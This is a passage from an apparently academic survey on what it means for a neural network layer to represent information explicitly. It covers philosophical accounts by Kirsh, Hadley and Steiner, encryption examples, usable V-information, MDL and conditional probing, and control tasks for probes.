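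Cummins discusses Dennett's example of a chess program designer who complains that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program states such a goal. Good opponents may frustrate the program's opening tactics in similar ways, until only the queen can protect its knights. The early queen moves would then come from the program and its opponents together, and studying the program's stored contents alone would not reveal them.

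### Kirsh and constant time

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that people's intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent. According to Steiner's account of the argument, these intuitions come from written language. A written word has a definite place on the page. Unless it is a word like "here", it keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence. It also has a definite meaning, which people who know the language grasp without having to translate.

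These properties usually occur together in written words, but they can occur separately in numerical notation. The digit 3 means thirty in 37 and three in 73, so its meaning depends on its position, yet anyone who has learned the notation reads both numerals at a glance. The expression "the fifth root of 3125" has a definite place on the page and a definite meaning, since it names the number 5, but most readers have to do some arithmetic to find that number. The expression is therefore explicit if explicitness means having a definite place and meaning, but not if it means being directly available.

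Kirsh gave priority to availability. In a passage that Steiner quotes, he wrote that explicitness is about how quickly a system can access and use information, and depends more on processes than on structure. He replaced the properties of words with conditions on reading. The system must be able to separate the symbols easily, identify each one trivially, and read it in constant time, and each symbol must fit within the system's attention span. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it activates in constant time.

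An operation takes constant time if the number of steps stays below a fixed limit, however large the input is. Finding the last digit of a numeral takes constant time if the reader can go straight to it. Under this criterion, binary and decimal both make oddness explicit, but only decimal makes divisibility by ten explicit, because a binary reader has to consult every digit and numerals can be any length. The criterion is more precise than "easily and quickly", and it excludes most of what a numeral implies, such as whether the number is prime.

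The criterion fits Marr's own examples less well. A reader who takes one digit at a time has to inspect every 0 to confirm that a numeral is a 1 followed only by 0s, which takes longer for longer numerals. For such a reader, a binary numeral does not make explicit that a number is a power of two. Another reader might add up all the digits in one step, as an artificial neuron does when it computes a weighted sum. The binary digits of a power of two add up to 1, and those of any other positive whole number add up to more, so this reader needs one addition and one comparison, however long the numeral is.

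In 1995 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had not shown ordinary usage of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused. He also objected that requiring constant time is much too strict. Sentences have no maximum length and longer ones take longer to read, so virtually no sentence of natural language would represent anything explicitly. Hadley offered definitions meant to preserve the clear cases. He argued that they also preserve the dispute over whether human minds represent beliefs and rules explicitly, a dispute that Kirsh's argument had threatened.

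Numerals support Hadley's objection. One has to read all twenty digits of a twenty-digit numeral to know which number it stands for, but only the last digit to know whether that number is odd. Under the constant-time criterion, numerals in general would explicitly represent whether their numbers are odd but not the numbers themselves, even though the purpose of numerals is to represent numbers.

Considering only symbols that fit within the reader's span of attention does not fix the criterion. If numerals have at most six digits, every question about them can be answered in bounded time. For example, a table with a million entries would settle whether each number is prime. The same problem arises for artificial neural networks. A layer with a fixed number of inputs performs the same number of operations on every input, so anything the rest of the network can compute from it in one pass takes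 constant time. To distinguish between formats in a network, one has to count the operations or restrict which kinds are allowed.

In later work Kirsh treated explicitness as a matter of degree, measured by how much computation a given creature must do to extract the information. The numeral 5 is more explicit than "the fifth root of 3125", which is more explicit than "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125". This largely answers Hadley's objection, because a long sentence can be somewhat less explicit than a short one and still be explicit. The measure also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five can simply retrieve the seventeenth root.

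### Steiner's alternative

Steiner objects to any definition of explicitness in terms of access. Ease of access, he argues, is a fact about the system's abilities, while explicitness should be a property of the vehicle, the physical structure that carries the content. He points to specialised parts of the mind whose states drive processing but are unavailable to the rest of the system. If explicitness required wide availability, these states would not represent anything explicitly. He also distinguishes being accessible from being accessed. Knowledge stored in the strengths of connections between neurons may be easy to call up even when no current activity expresses it, but Steiner wants to reserve "explicit" for what is currently active.

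By his definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if and only if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content at that time. The structure can be spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures. But if exactly the same active neurons carry two contents, they represent neither explicitly.

The definition handles the twenty-digit numeral well, because on a till's display the numeral has the function of carrying a price, however long it takes to read. But the definition distinguishes poorly between notations. It implies that a display showing "the fifth root of 3125" to convey the number 5 would represent 5 just as explicitly as one showing the numeral. Similarly, 37 and 100101 can both have the function of carrying thirty-seven, and the definition gives no way to express Marr's point that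 each makes different things easy to find out.

The definition also probably still depends on how a reader uses the representation. For example, the last digit of a numeral explicitly represents whether the number is odd only if it has that function, and on a till it does not. But suppose a city lets cars with odd registration numbers drive on certain days, and a gate opens or stays shut according to the last digit on the plate. The digit then plausibly does have that function, and the two cases differ only in what the rest of the system does with it.

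The rule against complete overlap raises another problem for probing. Probes for several variables often read the same activation vector, each with its own set of weights. If the whole vector is the physical structure, then under this rule it represents none of those variables explicitly. One could count each weighted pattern of activations as a separate structure, but only a reader with the right weights can pick out that pattern.

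Steiner's point about specialised systems counts against views that require explicit information to be available to the whole mind. Explicitness could still be relative to a reader, because the reader can be the next stage of visual processing. Steiner himself says that the user of an explicit content need not be the whole system.

### The encrypted file

Encryption shows more clearly than numerals how much explicitness depends on the reader. Suppose a company encrypts all its files with one strong cipher and one fixed key. Each encrypted file fully determines the original text, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be. An employee with the key can decrypt a file in time roughly proportional to its length. A thief who copies the disk but lacks the key has the same bits and can do practically nothing with them.

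The one-time pad is a different case. It combines each message with a random key of the same length, which the sender uses only once. Each bit of the ciphertext is the exclusive-or of a message bit and a key bit. If the message is 100101 and the key is 011100, the ciphertext is 111001. But the key 110011 would have produced the same ciphertext from the message 001010, which is ten instead of thirty-seven. For each of the 64 possible six-bit messages, exactly one key leads to this ciphertext, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext therefore leaves the probabilities of the messages exactly as they were. If $M$ is the message, $C$ the ciphertext and $K$ the key,

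$$I(M;C) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(M;C \mid K) = H(M).$$

The file encrypted with the company's cipher contains the information, but the thief has no practical way to use it. With a one-time pad, only the ciphertext and key together contain the information, so even unlimited computing power would not help a thief who had the ciphertext alone.

If the sender breaks the rule and uses the same key for every message, the ciphertexts carry information about the messages again, and a probe can easily extract it. With the key 011100, the first bit of the ciphertext always equals the first bit of the message, the second bit is always the opposite of the message's second bit, and so on. An experimenter with a modest number of messages and their ciphertexts can train a linear probe that decodes all later messages perfectly. The probe has in effect learned the key from the training labels. Another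 part of the same system could read the ciphertext as easily only if it had acquired the key in some other way, for instance through its own training.

A format is a mapping from contents to states, so a single state does not have a format by itself. The marks 100101 can be a binary numeral for thirty-seven or a decimal numeral for one hundred thousand one hundred and one. Format does not depend on the reader either, since a company's cipher is the same mapping whether or not a thief has the key. Explicitness does depend on the reader, because the mapping determines which operations would recover the content but not whether a given reader can perform them easily. An employee with the key and a thief without it may have the same encrypted file, in the same format, but only the employee can read it.

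Even a simple arrangement like a list depends on the operations available. In one of Simon's examples, a computer stores symbols in odd-numbered memory locations, and the location after each symbol holds the address of the next one. Two symbols can be adjacent on the list but far apart in the hardware, because the machine has a fast operation that goes from one to the other. Without that operation, the same memory contents would not function as a list. Simon therefore defined a representation by both its data types and its fast operations.

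### Contents that need no outside decoder

The content of a conscious experience does not seem to depend on how a reader decodes it. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, notes that the same string of bits can be a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, depending on how one decodes it. But the brain state of someone who sees a red square cannot also be an experience of a green triangle under another decoding scheme. Lässig concludes that conscious states must represent their contents unambiguously if brain-internal states alone determine experience, an assumption he acknowledges is controversial.

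He measures ambiguity as $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty about the interpretation $I$ that remains once one knows the representation $R$. He hypothesises that relations among neurons can reduce this ambiguity. To test this, he trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. He then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out from the weights alone which neuron stood for which digit. He calculated how similar each output neuron's incoming weights were to every other's, and compared these similarities with the average similarities in five networks whose neurons he had not shuffled. A program tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten neurons and kept the one that best matched these averages.

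For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, this identified every output neuron in all ten test networks. For networks trained without dropout, it identified 38%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so how far a network's internal relations determine what its neurons stand for cannot be judged from its performance on a task.

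Lässig considers the objection that his matching procedure is itself an external decoder. He replies that it discovers structure instead of imposing it, since a reference from networks of one architecture also works on networks of another. This is a good answer to the charge that the decoding scheme is arbitrary, because no one chose the similarities between the neurons the way a committee chose the JPEG format. But the reference pattern still came from networks whose labels were known. Lässig grants that he measured ambiguity given a context, which includes the kind of network and what there was to decode.

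Even if Lässig's argument succeeds, it concerns whether a content is determinate, not whether it is explicit. $H(I \mid R)$ is a conditional entropy, so it describes the uncertainty of a reader with unlimited computation. The difference appears in his own experiments, where his program could try every ordering of ten neurons but not of the 784 input neurons, one for each pixel. For those, he trained a decoder to estimate each neuron's distance from the centre of the image. Similarly, a long English text encrypted with a strong cipher and a short key has unambiguous content, because almost certainly only one key turns it into readable English, but in practice nobody can read it without the key.

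The reader can also be part of the system, as when one brain area reads another. Two identical brains contain identical readers, so the same contents would be explicit in both. An account based on readers is therefore compatible with the view that the brain alone fixes experience. But on this account, the activity in one brain area, or in one layer of a network, is not enough to determine what is explicit there.

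### Decoding across formats

A probe is a reader that the experimenter supplies, and its success does not establish that the system uses the format in which the experimenter has described the target. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison demonstrated this in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*. They examined a way of analysing brain scans in which researchers describe stimuli by a set of features, relate the features to brain activity, and conclude that the brain area's code is organised along those features. In a simulation, they decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, even though the binary code does not contain decimal features. Decoding can succeed whenever a systematic mapping connects the two schemes.

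Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even with a very restricted decoder. A number is a weighted sum of its digits in either notation:

$$37 = 3 \times 10 + 7 \times 1 = 1 \times 32 + 0 \times 16 + 0 \times 8 + 1 \times 4 + 0 \times 2 + 1 \times 1$$

A linear decoder can recover a number's size perfectly from either its decimal or its binary digits. The decoder's success therefore shows that size is easy to read, but doesn't show which notation the system uses.

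A different target can distinguish the two. In four binary digits, the numbers 0, 2, 8 and 10 are 0000, 0010, 1000 and 1010. Whatever weights a linear decoder uses, its scores for 0 and 10 have the same sum as its scores for 2 and 8, so no threshold can put 0 and 10, which are divisible by ten, on one side and 2 and 8 on the other. If the activations instead include one that is high exactly when the last decimal digit is 0, a single weight on that activation is enough. The pattern of successes and failures over many targets is therefore better evidence about a format than any one success.

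Such a comparison is informative only if the decoder has limits. A lookup table that lists a variable's value for each possible state can decode any recoverable variable in a single step. If such a decoder is allowed, every recoverable variable counts as explicit. A probe is evidence of what Baker and colleagues call a usable format only to the extent that its limits resemble those of the later stages that would use the information.

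## Measuring information relative to a limited reader

Mutual information is the same for the original pair of bits and the relabelled pair because it does not depend on how much work a reader has to do. One remedy is to keep the structure of the definition but limit the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with a quantity they call predictive V-information, or usable information.

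### Predictive families and V-entropy

The definition starts with a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, called the predictive family. Each predictor $f$ takes a representation $R$ and returns a probability for every possible value of the target $T$. It can also return probabilities without any input, which are written $f[\varnothing]$. The family of linear probes, for example, contains one predictor for each choice of weights and constant.

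If a predictor gives probability $p$ to the value that turns out to be true, its loss is $\log_2(1/p)$. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, a 50% guess costs 1 bit, and giving the truth only 1% costs 6.6 bits. V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve, without the input or with it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[\varnothing](T)}\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[R](T)}\right]$$

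Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and "inf" is the infimum, a value that the losses can approach as closely as one likes even if no predictor reaches it. Usable information is the difference between the two entropies:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

The measured information therefore depends on the probabilities that a probe assigns as well as on its accuracy. The audience probe, which is right 83% of the time, gains 0.34 bits over guessing if it always assigns its answer a probability of 83%. If it always assigns 99%, its mistakes add so much loss that the average is 1.14 bits, which is worse than guessing.

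Xu and colleagues impose one condition, which they call optional ignorance, on the family. If any predictor in the family returns some set of probabilities, the family must also contain a predictor that returns those probabilities whatever input it receives, and also when it receives none. The reader can then always ignore the representation. A linear probe does this by setting all its weights to zero and adjusting the constant term.

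Without optional ignorance, usable information could be negative. For example, a family might contain only one predictor for a fair coin toss. With no input, it gives heads a probability of 50%, but when it receives an unrelated random bit, it gives heads 90% or 10%, depending on the bit. Receiving this input raises its average loss from 1 bit to 1.74 bits. Optional ignorance excludes such families, and Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is then never negative and is zero when $R$ and $T$ are independent.

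### The unlimited reader as a special case

The average loss of any predictor has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[R](T)}\right] = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(p(T \mid R)\,\|\,f[R]\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they agree. If the family contains every possible function, one returns the true probabilities for every $R$, so the lowest loss is $H(T \mid R)$. By the same reasoning, the lowest loss without input is $H(T)$, so usable information equals mutual information.

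Even the best predictor in a restricted family may diverge from the true distribution of $T$ given the representation. If the family includes a predictor that outputs the overall frequency of each value of $T$, as the family of linear probes with a constant term does, this remaining divergence equals the gap between mutual information and usable information. The gap is the information about $T$ that the representation carries but no reader in the family can use.

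For some other families of predictors, usable information corresponds to a familiar statistic. If the predictors are linear and their errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. So neuroscientists who report how much variance a linear decoder explains are measuring usable information, up to a scale factor.

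### A logistic reader and exclusive-or

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two fair, independent bits, let $T$ be their exclusive-or, and let the family be the linear probes, with $p = \sigma(s)$ and a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. Because the score is a weighted sum,

$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).$$

$T$ is 1 for the inputs on the left and 0 for those on the right, so the inputs that need a high score have the same average score as those that need a low one. The loss is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upwards), so spreading the scores within either group around their average only increases the average loss. A probe therefore does best by giving all four inputs the same score. The best constant prediction is 50%, which has a loss of 1 bit, the same as predicting without the input, so the linear probes gain 0 bits.

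Judged by accuracy, however, a linear classifier can appear partly successful. One that answers 1 whenever at least one of the bits is 1 gets three of the four inputs right, or 75%, when chance is 50%. But any probabilities a linear probe could assign to those answers would have a higher average loss than guessing, because the error on 11 adds more loss than the three correct answers remove.

Now suppose the next layer keeps both bits and adds a neuron that computes their product. One artificial neuron is enough, since it can add the bits, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with zero. The target is then a weighted sum of the three activations:

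$$T = a + b - 2ab$$

Suppose a probe's score before the sigmoid is $k(2a + 2b - 4ab - 1)$. The score is $+k$ when $T$ is 1 and $-k$ when $T$ is 0, so the loss is always $\log_2(1 + e^{-k})$. The gain is 0.55 bits for $k = 1$, 0.93 bits for $k = 3$ and 0.99 bits for $k = 5$. It approaches 1 bit as the weights grow, so the usable information is 1 bit, because the definition uses the infimum.

| Representation | Mutual information with $T$ | Usable by linear probes |
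|---|---|---|
| The two bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The two bits and their product | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The relabelled pair | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The first bit only | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The layer computed the product from the two bits alone, yet usable information rose from 0 to 1 bit. Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to readers who could do the layer's computation before decoding, whereas a linear probe on the two bits cannot compute their product.

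The inequality holds again, and the layer cannot create usable information for the family, if applying the layer and then any predictor in the family is always equivalent to applying a single predictor in the family. A layer that only takes weighted sums therefore creates no usable information for linear probes, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can create a lot, which fits Alain and Bengio's finding that the biggest improvement in their digit network came at such a step.

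Measuring information relative to a limited reader makes precise the claim that a layer changes the format of information without adding any. The mutual information between the representation and a given target stays the same or falls, while the information usable by a given family of decoders rises. DiCarlo and colleagues describe an example in the visual system, the untangling of objects, where the family is linear decoders.

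To estimate usable information, a researcher trains a probe to minimise the loss and measures its average loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, for typical families, the error of an estimate from $N$ examples shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and is larger for more complex families. Limiting the reader also makes information easier to measure, because mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate.

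### A reader who has to learn

The definition assumes a reader who has already found the best predictor in the family, but a real probe has to find it from examples. Bayesian mutual information, which Pimentel and Cotterell introduced, includes this limitation. Their reader is an agent with a set of possible predictors and a prior, which states how plausible the agent finds each one before seeing any data. After $N$ labelled examples $d_N$, the agent updates these plausibilities by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average. Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the representation then reduces the agent's average loss:

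$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

This value can be negative, because an agent that is able to ignore an input may not know that it should. For example, if someone starts out believing that two fair, independent coins match two times out of three, seeing one coin makes their predictions about the other worse by 0.085 bits. Under suitable conditions, as the agent sees more examples, the value approaches the mutual information if the true distribution is among those the agent considers. Otherwise it approaches the usable information for the agent's family.

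Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on datasets ranging from a single example to whole collections of annotated sentences in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They compared fastText's word vectors with vectors chosen at random for each word. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so they carry the same mutual information with its part of speech. The information was nevertheless much harder for the probes to extract from the random vectors, and the gap closed only slowly as the data grew. With very few examples of English grammatical relations, probes using vectors from BERT and similar models overfitted and predicted worse than with no vectors at all. The fastText vectors improved predictions even with so few examples.

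Bayesian mutual information measures how quickly a particular learner can learn to use a representation. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer it partly because they consider the restriction to linear probes arbitrary. They still had to choose a set of predictors and a prior for their own learner, and they used small neural networks with Gaussian priors on the weights.

### Charging for the probe

A measure can also count the reader's complexity instead of setting a fixed limit on it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, the message would need about as many bits as the probe's total loss on the labels. Since Bob has no trained probe, the message must also convey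 one, so its total length measures both the probe's complexity and its errors.

They use two methods to calculate this length. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights. She and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$ over possible weights, and she describes a distribution $\beta$ of weights that work well, which takes $D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)$ bits. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits to send. With the online code, Alice sends the labels in batches instead of sending the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, she and Bob train the same probe on them, and she uses it to compress the next 0.1%. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat this with larger and larger batches. The message is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

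Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, an early language model. Its embedding layer gives each word a fixed vector, and two later layers take context into account. The researchers trained probes to predict either a word's part of speech or, as a control, a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A probe can learn the control tags only by memorising each word's tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: part of speech | Accuracy: random tags | Variational code: part of speech | Variational code: random tags |
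|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 bits | 612,000 bits |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer description for them. The variational method also prunes neurons the probe does not need. At the first layer, it left 55 and 35 neurons in the last two stages of the part-of-speech probe, compared with 272 and 260 in the random-tag probe.

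The code lengths also distinguished the trained ELMo from a copy with random weights above the embedding layer. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, while the online code was 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one. Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, and in most of their results they do. One exception is the second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model than for the trained one, but the online code was clearly longer.

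Description length can differ between representations that have the same usable information. A small nonlinear network can compute exclusive-or from the two bits, so for a family of such networks the usable information is 1 bit both before and after the layer adds the product. But a probe on the original bits has to learn the product, so its description is likely to be longer. This measure is also partly arbitrary, because a probe's code length depends on the agreed prior and the kind of network. Pimentel and Cotterell add that the total description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, so lengths are comparable only for the same set of labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the variational and online codes as the two standard ways of computing code lengths for deep networks.

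### Gain over a baseline

Researchers often subtract a probe's score on a simple baseline, such as fixed word vectors, from a probe's score on the layer they are studying. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that the result can be negative even when the layer contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. For example, a representation that encoded the part of speech only for words like "watch", which can be a noun or a verb, would score lower than the word vectors because most words are not ambiguous in this way.

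Their solution is to give the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe reads the baseline and the representation together, and the other reads the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference estimates conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$$

In ELMo, ordinary subtraction showed that the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about part of speech than the embedding layer, and the second had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the word vectors, gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Part of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word itself already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, ordinary subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional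 probing showed that the information missing from the word vectors remains usable much deeper into the network. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the trend for names or sentiment.

The baseline determines what such a result means. In Li and colleagues' audience experiment, the baseline could be counts of the words in the prompt. If certain words appear in every prompt of one kind and in none of the other, a linear probe on the counts recovers the whole bit, so no layer of Qwen3-14B can add anything.

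### Recent uses

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) used the measure to compare human and machine readers. The researchers took more than six million product listings from Etsy, an online marketplace, and had the language model GPT-5-mini decide which ones to select. They then trained another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict these decisions with and without the text of the listing. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change. The result illustrates how much usable information depends on the reader, but it does not isolate the effect of format, because the sellers wrote different text and mutual information may have risen too.

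Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, extend the idea to comparisons between representations. They count two layers as similar if maps from a given family can reconstruct each layer from the other, and they score the similarity by the share of variance the reconstruction captures. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition models using three families: rotations, rotations with rescaling, and all affine maps (weighted sums plus a constant). For every pair, the score rose as the family grew. Two layers can therefore look different to a reader limited to rotations but nearly identical to one that can use any affine map.

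### The choice of family

Usable information makes explicitness a measurable matter of degree that depends on the target and the reader, as Marr's example of numerals suggests it should. But someone has to choose the family of predictors before measuring it, and that choice alone can determine the result. If the family includes every lookup table, all recoverable variables are fully usable, and if it contains only constant predictions, none are.

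Changing the family can also reverse a comparison. Suppose readers can see only whether the two digits of a pair differ, and can assign any probabilities to the values of $T$ in each case. They get 1 bit about $T$ from the original pair but 0 bits from the relabelled pair, because its digits differ exactly when the original first bit is 1, and that bit alone carries no information about $T$. Linear probes get 0 bits from the original pair and 1 bit from the relabelled one, so which pair is more explicit depends on the family of readers.

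The definition gives no grounds for excluding a family because no real system reads in such an odd way. The problem also arises with families that are not contrived. Xu and colleagues examined methods that train a network to produce features from which a second network, the adversary, cannot predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the features hid the attribute well from the kind of adversary used in training, but other kinds of network could often extract it.

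Limiting an observer's computing time instead of the form of the predictors still requires someone to choose the limit. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the size of the model in the shortest description of some data that an observer with a given computing budget can use. It measures the structure that such an observer can learn, and the rest of the description is information that looks random to the observer. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) groups epiplexity with V-information because both depend on the observer. Epiplexity needs no target variable, which makes it useful for judging training data but means it cannot be used to determine whether a layer makes a particular variable explicit.

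Almudévar and Ortega regard having to choose a family as a "crucial design freedom", because it lets users decide what counts as similar for their application. This is reasonable for an engineer who knows which classifier will read the features. A claim that a variable is explicit for the network itself allows less freedom, because the network's later layers already exist and can compute only certain functions. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, and say that the reasons for choosing it must come from outside the theory. On this view, the measure defines explicitness only together with an assumption that the word "explicit" usually hides, and researchers who use the measure must state that assumption. If they disagree about whether a layer makes something explicit, they can then check whether the disagreement is about the layer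 or the reader.

### Usable information that a system does not use

Even measuring with the right family would not show that a system uses the information. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, gives a minimal case with two systems that must compute $x \oplus \theta$, the exclusive-or of a visible bit $x$ and a hidden bit $\theta$. Each system works out $\theta$ from one solved example and stores it in a register. When asked for the probability that $\theta$ is 1, both answer correctly. On new problems, one system combines $x$ with the register, while the other ignores the register and answers $x$.

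The registers are identical, so each contains 1 bit of usable information about $\theta$ for any family of predictors that includes the correct one and a 50% guess. The first system never makes an error, but the second is wrong whenever $\theta$ is 1, which is half the time. This is possible because usable information depends on how well the best reader in the family can predict $\theta$, and the part of the second system that solves the problems is not that reader.

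One could assign the second system 0 bits by allowing its family only constant predictions. Wu notes that this restriction would be a further assumption that does not follow from the system's failure. The same register guides the system's answers about probability, so the system can use the bit for one purpose and ignore it for another.

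## How the choice of probe changes the verdict

Usable information is defined only relative to a family of predictors, which the experimenter fixes by choosing a probe. The experimenter also chooses how to code the target, for instance whether to label the discs on a game board by colour or by owner. Either choice can determine whether a layer counts as representing a variable.

### Probes that do the work themselves

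If a researcher uses a modern image classifier as a probe to test whether the pixels of a photograph explicitly represent the animal in it, the probe will succeed only because the classifier can recognise animals from pixels. Its success doesn't show that the pixels represent the animal explicitly.

Simpler probes can have the same problem. As Pimentel and colleagues note in their paper on BERT, a network with a single hidden layer can compute practically any function of its input if that layer is wide enough. With enough training examples, such a probe could extract a target from any layer of the model that retains the information, however much processing that takes.

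A probe can also succeed by memorising. Most English words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that identifies a word and has learned its usual label will often be right. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) labelled 86% of English words correctly by looking up each word in a table of labels from the training data.

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take a network's temperature at many points. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

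### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo's first contextual layer to predict the part of speech of each word in English sentences, using 45 tags. Their control task, which Voita and Titov later used, assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that the probe has to memorise. If "run" drew the adjective tag, it counted as an adjective in every sentence.

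Because words recur, a probe that has memorised the tags also does well on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
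| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The larger MLPs were only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech but more than 20 points more accurate on random tags, so their small advantage on the real task could come from their greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the one-layer MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, then the most common method of restraining probes, did not reliably help, and it slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on parts of speech.

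The simplest probe was not clearly the best on a harder task, which was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task randomly gave each vocabulary item one of three rules, which were to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. A two-layer MLP reached 93.9%, but its selectivity was only 1.9. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and they accepted that a researcher might reasonably choose the MLP.

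Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely on remembering each word's usual tag.

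Their explanation also exposes a weakness of the measure, because accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. If a layer made words harder to identify but left parts of speech just as readable, its selectivity would rise even though it encoded parts of speech no better. Conversely, if a representation has one entry per vocabulary word, with 1 for the current word and 0 for all others, even a linear probe can learn any random tag for every word it has seen in training, because each word has its own weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection after finding that a probe based on prompting the language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, which contradicted the study's other evidence.

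A control task works only if its random labels follow a pattern that recurs in the test data. Each prompt in the audience experiment on Qwen3-14B was different, so with random labels any probe would score about 50% on new prompts, and its selectivity would be its accuracy on the real labels minus 50 points. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to properties of whole sentences.

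One way to check what a probe relies on is to identify a shortcut it might be using and build a control around it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other connection between state and label. All 50 probes at the layers analysed scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

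A control task rules out only the shortcut it tests for. A probe that scores higher on the real labels than on random word tags could still be relying on position or some other cue, so Barez and colleagues are too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target.

### The argument for bigger probes

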